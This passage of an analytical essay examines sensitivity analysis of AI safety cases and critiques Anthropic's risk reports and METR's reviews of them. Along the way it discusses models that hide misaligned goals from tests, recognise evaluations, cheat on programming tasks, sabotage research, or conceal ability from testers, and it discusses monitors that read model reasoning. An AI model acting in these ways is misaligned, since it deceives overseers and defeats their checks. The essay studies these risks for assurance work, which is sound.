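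*Nondimensionalization, Variational Inequalities and Uncertainty Quantification in a Morphoelastic Model* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in a simulation of how burns heal. No single input explained much about why some runs failed, and no pair stood out either. This suggests that three or more inputs acted together, an effect that changing one input at a time would have missed.

If each confidence in the fragment is equally likely to take any value within 0.1 of its stated value, detection accounts for 23% of the variance in the product, and interactions between the parts account for only 2%.

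Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, divides a change among the factors behind it, instead of dividing a variance. In the invented example, cyber damage rises from \$20 million to \$68 million a year. The growth in the number of criminal groups adds \$6 million if it happens before the other changes and almost \$16 million if it happens after them. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of the changes. Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the damage, where the order makes no difference and each factor's share depends only on how much that factor grew. In the example, the attacker's chance of success accounts for 39% of the increase, the number of groups and the number of attempts for 21% each, and the damage per attack for 18%.

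An analyst can use the same method to divide up the shortfall between 0.174 and certainty.

| Part of the fragment | Confidence | Product if this part were certain | Share of the shortfall (Shapley) | Share of the variance (first-order Sobol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a day | 0.6 | 0.29 | 29% | 23% |
| Side-claim that the shutdown drill was realistic | 0.7 | 0.25 | 20% | 17% |
| Shutdown within a day; side-claim for detection; no delay between steps | 0.8 each | 0.22 | 13% each | 13% each |
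| Revision within five days; its side-claim | 0.9 each | 0.19 | 6% each | 10% each |

The order in the Sobol column is the same as in the others because every range is equally wide. If someone studied the monitoring system and narrowed the range for detection to 0.02 either side of 0.6, detection's share of the variance would fall to 1%, but its share of the shortfall would still be 29%. The developer would then have good reason to build better monitoring rather than study detection further.

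### What drove the uncertainty in SaferAI's models

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to work out how much each of four factors contributed when AI raised the estimated damage in their nine cyber scenarios. No factor contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts did not contribute most in any. They ignored the signs of the contributions and scaled them to add up to 100% in each scenario, so a factor can have a large share of a very small change.

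For uncertainty, Murray and colleagues used a different measure, Borgonovo's delta. It compares the distribution of total damage with the distribution that remains once one factor is fixed, and averages the distance between them over that factor's possible values. This suits estimates with a long tail, where a few extreme outcomes can make up most of the variance. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total damage, and they conclude that all four contribute similarly. That doesn't quite follow, since one factor could contribute twice as much as each of the others and still leave most of the uncertainty unexplained.

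The result also depends on the input ranges, which in eight of the nine scenarios were the narrow ones from the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues expect that work on the quantities, which the human experts disagreed about most, may be more useful at first.

All nine models treat benchmark scores as accurate. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the AI model hid it, every estimate based on its scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this, if added to the calculation, would "dominate any other parameter".

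### How wrong a judgement would have to be

A decision-maker can use break-even analysis to work out how wrong a judgement would have to be to reverse the decision. Shares of variance do not show whether any judgement could reverse it.

Suppose the developer has improved the fragment until confidence in each of its seven parts is 99.5%. The product is 96.6%, and the decision-maker requires 95%. If the other six parts stayed the same, confidence in any one part could fall to 97.9% before the case failed, which means the doubt about it could quadruple. But if the experts were overconfident about all seven parts, the case would fail once the doubt about each rose from 0.5% to 0.73%. The second limit is more relevant, because a person who is overconfident on one question is often overconfident on others. A reader can compare either limit with her own opinion without having to accept anyone's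 range.

An analyst can also drop one expert and recalculate. Suppose the original 0.6 for detection is the average of five answers: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. Dropping the most pessimistic expert raises the product for the whole fragment from 0.17 to 0.21, and dropping the most optimistic lowers it to 0.15. Changing the aggregation rule has a similarly small effect here. The product is 0.20 with the median of the five answers and 0.18 with the geometric mean of odds. For the two groups of forecasters who disagreed about existential risk, however, the choice of rule changed the answer sevenfold.

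Sometimes a single expert decides the outcome. In the earlier example, the panel's mean damage estimate was \$120 million, and dropping the ninth expert halves it to \$60 million. If the limit were \$100 million, the decision would depend on whether she was included. She may be the only one who is right, so her influence is a reason to examine her arguments closely, not to exclude her. If the experts answered every question, the test should remove all of one expert's answers together, since someone who is pessimistic about detection may well be pessimistic about shutdown too.

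Replacing the structure of the calculation can matter more than either of these changes. The product requires each step to meet its own deadline, but the claim only requires the steps to take no more than seven days in total. Suppose that detection takes one day with probability 0.6 and three days with probability 0.3, and otherwise comes too late. Revision takes three days with probability 0.5 and five days with probability 0.4, and otherwise takes too long. If the calculation uses the total time instead, three-day detection followed by three-day revision meets the limit, and confidence in the claim rises from 0.17 to 0.22. The best repair is now to make the side-claim about the shutdown drill certain, which gives 0.32, while making detection always take one day still gives 0.29.

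*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) contains a more extreme case, from a Bayesian network of opinions about AI. In a part of the network about risks, age explained 85.1% of the variance in one opinion about EU regulation. In the full network, views on whether AI makes life easier and whether it is uncontrollable explained most of the variance. A ranking of inputs is therefore only as reliable as the model structure used to produce it, so a developer should repeat the ranking with at least one other plausible structure.

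### Which doubts to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues used the fragment to decide which of two defeaters to address first. The detection defeater is that new types of attack carried out without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks in the past. They assumed that refuting it would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and the product from 0.17 to 0.25. The shutdown defeater is that managers under pressure would keep the model online. Refuting it would raise confidence in shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, and the product from 0.17 to 0.20. With both refuted, overall confidence would still be only 0.28.

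Barrett and colleagues list the shutdown defeater as an attack on the side-claim that the drill was realistic, but in the second calculation they raise the confidence in the shutdown claim itself. If refuting the defeater instead raised confidence in the side-claim from 0.7 to 0.9, the product would be 0.22.

They would first investigate any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument, then those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

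$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

Probability is the chance that the defeater is correct, impact is the gain in overall confidence if it is refuted, and the $w$'s are weights the team chooses. With all weights at 1, the detection defeater scores $(0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38$ and the shutdown defeater scores $(0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85$.

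The example is too easy to test the formula, because the detection defeater is more likely to be correct, has more impact and takes less effort, so it comes first whatever the weights. Barrett and colleagues point out that impact is about ten times smaller than probability here and so hardly affects the score, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis of the weights. That analysis would also show that $w_E$ can never change the order, because it divides every score by the same number. A team short of staff therefore cannot use it to favour investigations that take less effort, although Barrett and colleagues intended the weights to allow for circumstances like that.

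Adding probability to impact also mixes two aims. A team might investigate a defeater to discover a fatal flaw early, or to gain confidence by refuting it. A defeater that is 90% likely to be correct would score 1.5 and rank above the detection defeater if both took the same effort, even if refuting it would add no confidence. A team could avoid this by listing the chance of finding a serious flaw separately from the expected gain in confidence, each beside the effort required.

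Barrett and colleagues also assume that the defeaters are independent, though they acknowledge that one test may bear on several of them and that fixing one problem may make another irrelevant.

### One weakness in several branches

A safety argument drawn as a tree has no lines between its branches, so a factor that affects several branches does not appear as a single item that an analyst could vary. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) describe coming across this problem when, after a safety case had been released, one piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it.

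Their remedy is to attach notes to each piece of evidence. The notes record who produced it, who approved it and when, which equipment they used, how many pages it has, and whether the approver reviewed the content or only the procedure. A program then searches the notes for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it lowers confidence in all evidence involving the suspect person or device and recalculates the whole argument.

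Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an invented but realistic argument about a train control system, with 105 nodes, 42 of them evidence. The program flagged that an approver called Jane Green had signed off a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top-level claim by about two-thirds. (Hobbs and colleagues give the figure as 67.68%, though they themselves warn against spurious precision.) Three hours may be long enough to read 29 pages properly, but it is useful to know how much the argument depends on one person, because the developer can then have someone else check her work.

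Changing one branch of the fragment at a time understates such a problem. Suppose the same contractor supplied the evidence for detection, revision and shutdown, and that distrusting the contractor would cut confidence in each claim by a quarter. Cutting confidence in one claim lowers the product from 0.17 to 0.13, while cutting it in all three lowers the product to 0.07. In an AI safety case, the shared factor might be an automatic grader that marks most of the tests, or a single team that wrote all the prompts.

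The method finds only the kinds of link that someone thought to record, and the list of possible kinds has no clear end once it includes suppliers and their suppliers. Hobbs and colleagues found adding the notes by hand tedious, though a company could fill in most of them from its document system. They also admit that staff could easily cheat, for example by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it.

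### Scenarios nobody included

Varying the numbers in an argument cannot reveal a route to harm that the argument leaves out. In its published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claims that an AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A sensitivity analysis would vary the confidence that the model lacks these abilities, but it could not reveal a way to cause such harm without them.

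*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million within 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. Only the first counts as severe by the reviewers' definition, which starts at \$1 billion for financial losses, and both were accidents. They still show that one approved change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight. Adjusting the stealth figure would not have revealed this.

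An analyst can at least test how much an omission would matter. Such models often include a "leak" term, the probability that something outside the model produces the outcome. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. In the improved fragment, where the product is 96.6%, a leak of 1.6% is enough to lower confidence to the required 95%. Few people would claim to know that the failures missing from their list have a combined probability below 1.6%.

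### Who should set the ranges

An author who chooses narrow ranges can make almost any conclusion look robust. If each of the seven parts at 99.5% can vary by 0.2 percentage points, the worst combination gives 95.2% and the case passes. At 0.3 points it gives 94.5% and the case fails, and no expert can justify one of these ranges over the other.

The people who make a judgement should therefore give its range at the same time, before anyone has calculated the result, as the IDEA protocol already does. The analyst should convert the ranges to the same confidence level, such as 90%, before comparing them across experts. If seed questions show that a panel's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide. The range for the whole panel must also cover the disagreement among its members. The five answers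 about detection ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so testing only 0.5 to 0.7 would leave out three of the five experts.

The developer should not be able to narrow these ranges without new evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they see the developer's assessment. It makes sense for reviewers to set their own ranges before seeing the developer's, too. If the reviewers' range is wider, the analysis should use it until the developer can justify a narrower one.

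All this takes time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites earlier findings that the extra effort discourages practitioners from using quantitative methods at all. A developer can save work by starting with deliberately wide ranges for every part and asking experts for careful ones only where the wide range could change the decision. Starting with narrow ranges would save as much work, but it could lead the developer to overlook the judgement that matters most.

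## How AI developers report judgements of risk, and what reviewers found

Testing a judgement by varying it requires a number or range to start from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of risk reports since October 2025, but they usually state the risk itself as a phrase such as "very low", at the end of a long argument, rather than as a number or range. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed three of these arguments with access to unpublished evidence. Readers can work out from its reviews whose judgement the phrases expressed and how well the evidence supported them.

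### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote the first report for practice. Its safety policy required it to show, once its models became capable enough, that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to an acceptable level. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this out on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began. They found a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk, which they defined as the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

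They titled the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a limit set in advance. That is candid, but a reader can't do a break-even analysis without such a limit.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor METR's review gives a probability for "very low". Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. If "moderately confident" means 80% for each claim, and the doubts are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong. At 70%, the chance is 9%. Bowman and colleagues agreed that the two claims were not enough alone, so they also assessed nine specific routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models. They concluded that each route added little risk,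 and much of the reduction from 4% or 9% to "very low" has to come from those nine assessments.

Two teams reviewed drafts of the report, one from Anthropic (Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger) and one from METR. Both accepted the report's conclusion but doubted parts of its argument. Bowman and colleagues disclosed that they had chosen to publish without resolving some disagreements. Anthropic released both reviews alongside the report.

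METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and "mostly" agreeing with two. It also noted whether each problem would change the conclusion, so readers can see which doubts matter. But "mostly agree" could mean that METR thought the risk was slightly higher than Anthropic did, or ten times higher. METR also stated its verdict inconsistently, calling the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later on. This mattered little in 2025, but ten months later news outlets reported on the difference between the two phrases.

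The review also led Anthropic to correct its claim that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had made the claim in response to a checklist of assumptions that METR asked it to confirm. Such pressure matters because monitors read the reasoning for signs of bad intent, and training could teach a model to leave those signs out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader cannot tell whether this came close to changing the verdict. METR asked Anthropic to state in future which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

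### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research and development "very low". It rated novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

AI that can do researchers' work could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI development itself. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on how likely such effects were. It did not give its experts' estimates or the range, though a decision-maker would want to know how far apart the experts were. Anthropic based its rating on a narrower claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate research, and used AI research as a stand-in for other fields.

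Tests no longer supported even the narrower claim very well. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. It scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher. The test's designer had set that threshold by judgement. The tests could not rule the ability out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 members of its technical staff.

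The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and surrounding software. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

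METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low but finds the evidence for it inadequate. METR wrote two versions, the original, which reviews the report as it stood in April 2026, and an update that accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advises readers to use the original.

METR's clearest objection is that the lowest answer covers any chance below 50%, so a person who thinks the chance is 1% has to tick the same box as a person who thinks it is 45%. If all 16 people had ticked it, their average could still have been anything from 0 to just under 50%, which is a poor basis for "very low". The first round of answers looks worse, because the average was somewhere between 22% and 66% if "likely" means at least 50% and "already possible" means 100%.

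METR proposed either adding a box for "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people write in any percentage. The second option is better because 16 written percentages would show the spread of opinion and let an analyst try different ways of combining them.

The follow-up conversations are a subtler problem. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to expect strong pressure, and graded the issue minor. But even without any pressure, talking only to the five people with worrying answers creates a bias, because Anthropic could discover only misreadings that made answers more worrying. If one of the other eleven had answered "unlikely" because they pictured a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, nobody would have found out. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would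 have taken a few more hours.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR graded this as a significant issue and offered a more accurate summary: 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer. It also noted that the survey asked about "modest" improvements in the surrounding software, and that Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its report. METR dropped both points from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix them.

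The survey's wording also suggested the expected answer. Its opening lines described it to staff as a main input for ruling in or out ASL-4, the company's next level of safeguards, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but asked for neutral wording. It rated this issue minor as well.

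A more serious doubt is whether these people could know the answer. METR's own trial had found that programmers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used for long. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6, and METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access people had and for how long. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, and this wide range suggests poor measurement. The highest estimate implies about six times as much output, relative to working without AI, as the lowest. Different jobs must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

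Anthropic published this range and the reasons people gave for saying no. They said, for example, that the model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. These reasons are more useful than the count of zero because someone can test them by giving the model a week-long task.

METR considered the small sample a minor issue, which seems right. If the 16 respondents were a random sample, five worrying answers would be consistent with 11% to 59% of all technical staff sharing that view. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would only measure more precisely what staff believe. Colleagues who use the same model and talk to one another also tend to share mistakes, so 16 of them provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent judges.

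### The steps around the survey

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it expected AI to automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how AI and human experts perform in each field.

The second gap concerns what the staff were asked to rule out. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and METR objected that a model could cause the same dangers by greatly speeding up research. Suppose running experiments and writing code take 90% of a team's time, and AI does all of this work almost instantly. The team then works about ten times as fast, although people still make every decision about what to work on. Staff asked whether the model was a drop-in replacement could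 truthfully answer no, because it would still lack the judgement to set priorities.

Anthropic's own standard supports METR's point. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which the same report cites, define the dangerous capability as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models fell short of this, based on an analysis that dealt mainly with full automation. It had also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought progress had been steady over the past year, but it had "low confidence" in that finding.

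Wording adds to the difficulty. In one section, Anthropic said the evidence was enough to consider this risk "low" and then rated it "very low". METR graded these as separate claims. It agreed that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to call it even low.

The report also gives figures from a trial of how far AI helps people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53 and its threshold for stricter safeguards as 2.8. If the 25% is treated as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so the result does not settle whether the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Readers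 can check that decision against these figures, which they could not do if the report had only described the risk as "very low".

### Agreeing with the conclusion on other evidence

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The second reason is fairly strong, since many researchers would like to automate their own work and some of them would surely have announced it if they had succeeded.

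Evidence from the months of public use came after the release, so it can help a company decide whether to keep a model on the market but not whether to release it. The grades in METR's review also depend on this later evidence. METR graded no issue as critical, but said it would probably have done so for some if the outside evidence had not existed and Anthropic had failed to supply more. The lack of critical issues therefore does not show that the original argument was nearly good enough.

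Months without incident are weaker evidence about sabotage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relied on the same survey and reported its result as "0 of 16". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) calls this somewhat overstated, given the five respondents who first answered otherwise. METR again agreed with the overall verdict that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and again said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

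One of the claims behind that verdict was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR said it was "uncertain" about this claim, partly because models can often recognise that they are being tested. A model hiding such goals would probably also behave well in its first few weeks after public release. If, to use invented figures, a harmless model had a 99% chance of getting through those weeks without a major incident and a deceptive model had a 95% chance, the absence of an incident should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model is deceptive.

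Anthropic examined eight routes to sabotage. METR only "mostly" agreed about three of them because they all relied on the same tests of the model's alignment. If those tests missed something, all three risk estimates would be too low. The total risk also depends on what "low" means for each route. If each of the eight had a one in 1,000 chance, the total could be nearly one in 125.

Two of METR's complaints concern claims that nobody could prove wrong. Anthropic made few predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail at, and it didn't say even roughly how often a model would have to misbehave before that counted as a sign of dangerous goals. On one of METR's own sets of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs, which METR treated as a weak sign of misaligned goals. Because Anthropic stated no frequency, it could accept this result, or even a rate of 20%,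 without changing its conclusion.

METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments, on how well the model could carry out a hidden side task, had flaws in its method. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR therefore became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors no one had caught. Both changes are reasonable, but someone who saw only a corrected score would have had no reason to worry more about the other experiments.

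Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor issues. METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026), so readers can see which objections led to changes.

### How independent the reviews were

METR disclosed several limits on its independence. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic read each review before publication, mainly to remove confidential information. Anthropic could also veto publication of either 2026 review. It did not use the veto, and METR's only change was to reword one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

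A veto is most harmful when nobody knows that a review exists, since a company could then commission several and publish only the most favourable. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if no review was published. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to avoid a veto. It is hard to know whether METR did, though its use of the word "inadequate" suggests it did not.

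METR also depended on Anthropic for facts. Anthropic showed it every passage cut from the public version of the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), but METR could not directly check the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, and had interviewed one by the time it published.

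METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which was its own assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. According to METR, the companies let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

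A company can still influence such a report by refusing permission to publish the most revealing evidence. METR's statement about omissions is therefore valuable, because readers can learn from it whether the published evidence is roughly what the conclusions are based on.

METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. In a random sample of that size, a result of 31% (five in 16) would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with more than 20 for a sample of 16. The doubt about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work applies equally to both surveys.

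### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has revised its sabotage rating, which it now calls a misalignment risk rating, several times in 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The comparison is useful because it shows the direction of change, but it doesn't show how large the change is. If each new model doubled the risk, three models in a row could each get this rating while the risk grew eightfold.

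In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the risk "remains" very low. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model.) A copy on another website has "low" instead of "very low", which may be an earlier wording or a copying error. The phrases are so similar that few readers would notice a revision or an error.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the August 2026 Risk Report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic repeated the new rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, and said it reflected "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

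Anthropic deserves credit for stating the change, its date and its cause, but its explanation is ambiguous. The incidents may only have widened the range of risks that Anthropic considers possible, which can raise the mean without moving the median, as with the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds. Or they may have convinced Anthropic that misalignment is more common than it had thought, which would raise the median too. More research might bring the rating back down in the first case, but in the second Anthropic would have to change its models or its safeguards. Readers could have distinguished the two cases if Anthropic had given a median and a 90% range from before and after the incidents.

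Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research also went from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to Webull, Anthropic said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. But Anthropic had used both phrases for this risk in February, so the estimate itself may not have changed. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it "continues" to assess the risk as low.

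For misalignment, the August report has a more explicit structure than its predecessors. Anthropic separated misalignment it had already observed from misalignment it might have missed, and divided the second kind according to whether it would appear everywhere or only in certain situations. For each type it broke the expected harm into factors, roughly as follows:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{harm if present} \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

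This structure suits a sensitivity analysis, but Anthropic described most of the factors in words rather than numbers. For severe misalignment that would appear everywhere, it considers the first factor very low and the last somewhat low. Two readers could believe they agree with Anthropic and still assign different numbers to these words. One might take them to mean 0.1% and 10%, which multiply to 0.01%. The other might take them to mean 2% and 30%, which multiply to 0.6%, or 60 times as much.

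Several factors also depend on the claim that the models probably cannot undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Where Anthropic has seen no sign of some kind of misalignment, it relies on this claim to conclude that the misalignment is probably absent. If the claim is wrong, many of the low ratings are wrong too. Outside reviewers should examine this claim first, and a stated probability for it would help readers more than one for any other claim.

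When the blogger thezvi commented on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of it but had not done so. The report disclosed that Anthropic had handled 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, Anthropic had listed such filters among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" rating for known weapons. The number of chats does not show how much risk they added, which depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. But a reviewer might have found the gap before August by asking Anthropic to confirm that the filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to cover, the kind of confirmation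 METR requested in its checklist for other assumptions in the pilot.

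## What to disclose, and how readers understand stated uncertainty

When Anthropic changed a risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers had to guess how large the change was. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades. Some of their best evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports use terms such as "very unlikely" and define each as a range of probabilities.

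### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and say what probability the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the sentences, and others could also open the panel's table of definitions. The rest saw a range of percentages beside each probability term, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

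The panel defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Participants who saw no numbers in the text gave a median estimate of 33% for both terms. Including numbers in the text lowered the medians to 24% and 17%, and reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped much less. For the four main terms, participants gave ranges that agreed fully with the definitions 6% of the time without the table and 14% with it.

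Readers' errors were mostly towards 50%. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, so a developer who writes "very low" to reassure people may alarm some of them. Double negatives are probably not the main cause, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Awkward sentences could still explain part of the pattern. One called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent, and anyone who missed the double negative would have answered far too high.

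More surprisingly, half of the participants who saw a numerical range beside "very unlikely" still answered 17% or more. They may have been giving their own opinions about the climate instead of the authors'.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, a 2014 study asked more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries about similar sentences. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the panel defines it as above 90%. Putting numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

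Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people, about half of them Australian, on sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how far the range of probabilities each reader assigned to a term overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when the sentences gave no numbers and 66% when they gave the official range in brackets after the term. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up box made little difference. They also report that participants in one of Budescu's surveys opened a linked table only one time in eight. A developer who defines "low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers not to look it up.

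These experiments are a slightly easy test of the bracketed ranges, because the right answer is printed beside the question and a reader could copy it. The results show that many readers notice a printed range and accept it as what the authors meant, but not that those readers would make better decisions.

Specialists also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. A possible reason is that a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is already high for someone planning to ski the slope. Similarly, two AI experts might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but one might call it "low" because 1% is a small number and the other "high" because it is far more than anyone should accept.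 A reader who saw only their words would think they disagreed about the risk.

Misunderstandings like this can last because people mostly use such words consistently themselves and assume others use them the same way. Budescu and colleagues call the result "an illusion of communication".

### Whether stating a range costs trust

A company might still prefer words if it feared that stating its uncertainty would make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as a British unemployment figure of 1,484,000. One group saw only the number, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third was also told that the number was somewhat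 uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no uncertainty stated, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague sentence, from about 4.6 to 4.2. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21.

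The team then tested a numeric range on the live BBC News website. Among 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline rate of 3.9% thought the figure was less certain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians behind it measurably less.

A larger replication gave similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both, by 0.26 and 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain,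 a range did not significantly lower trust in the figures for either current or forecast deaths. The forecast is closer than the current figure to what an AI developer has to report, though epidemiologists could check their forecast within a week.

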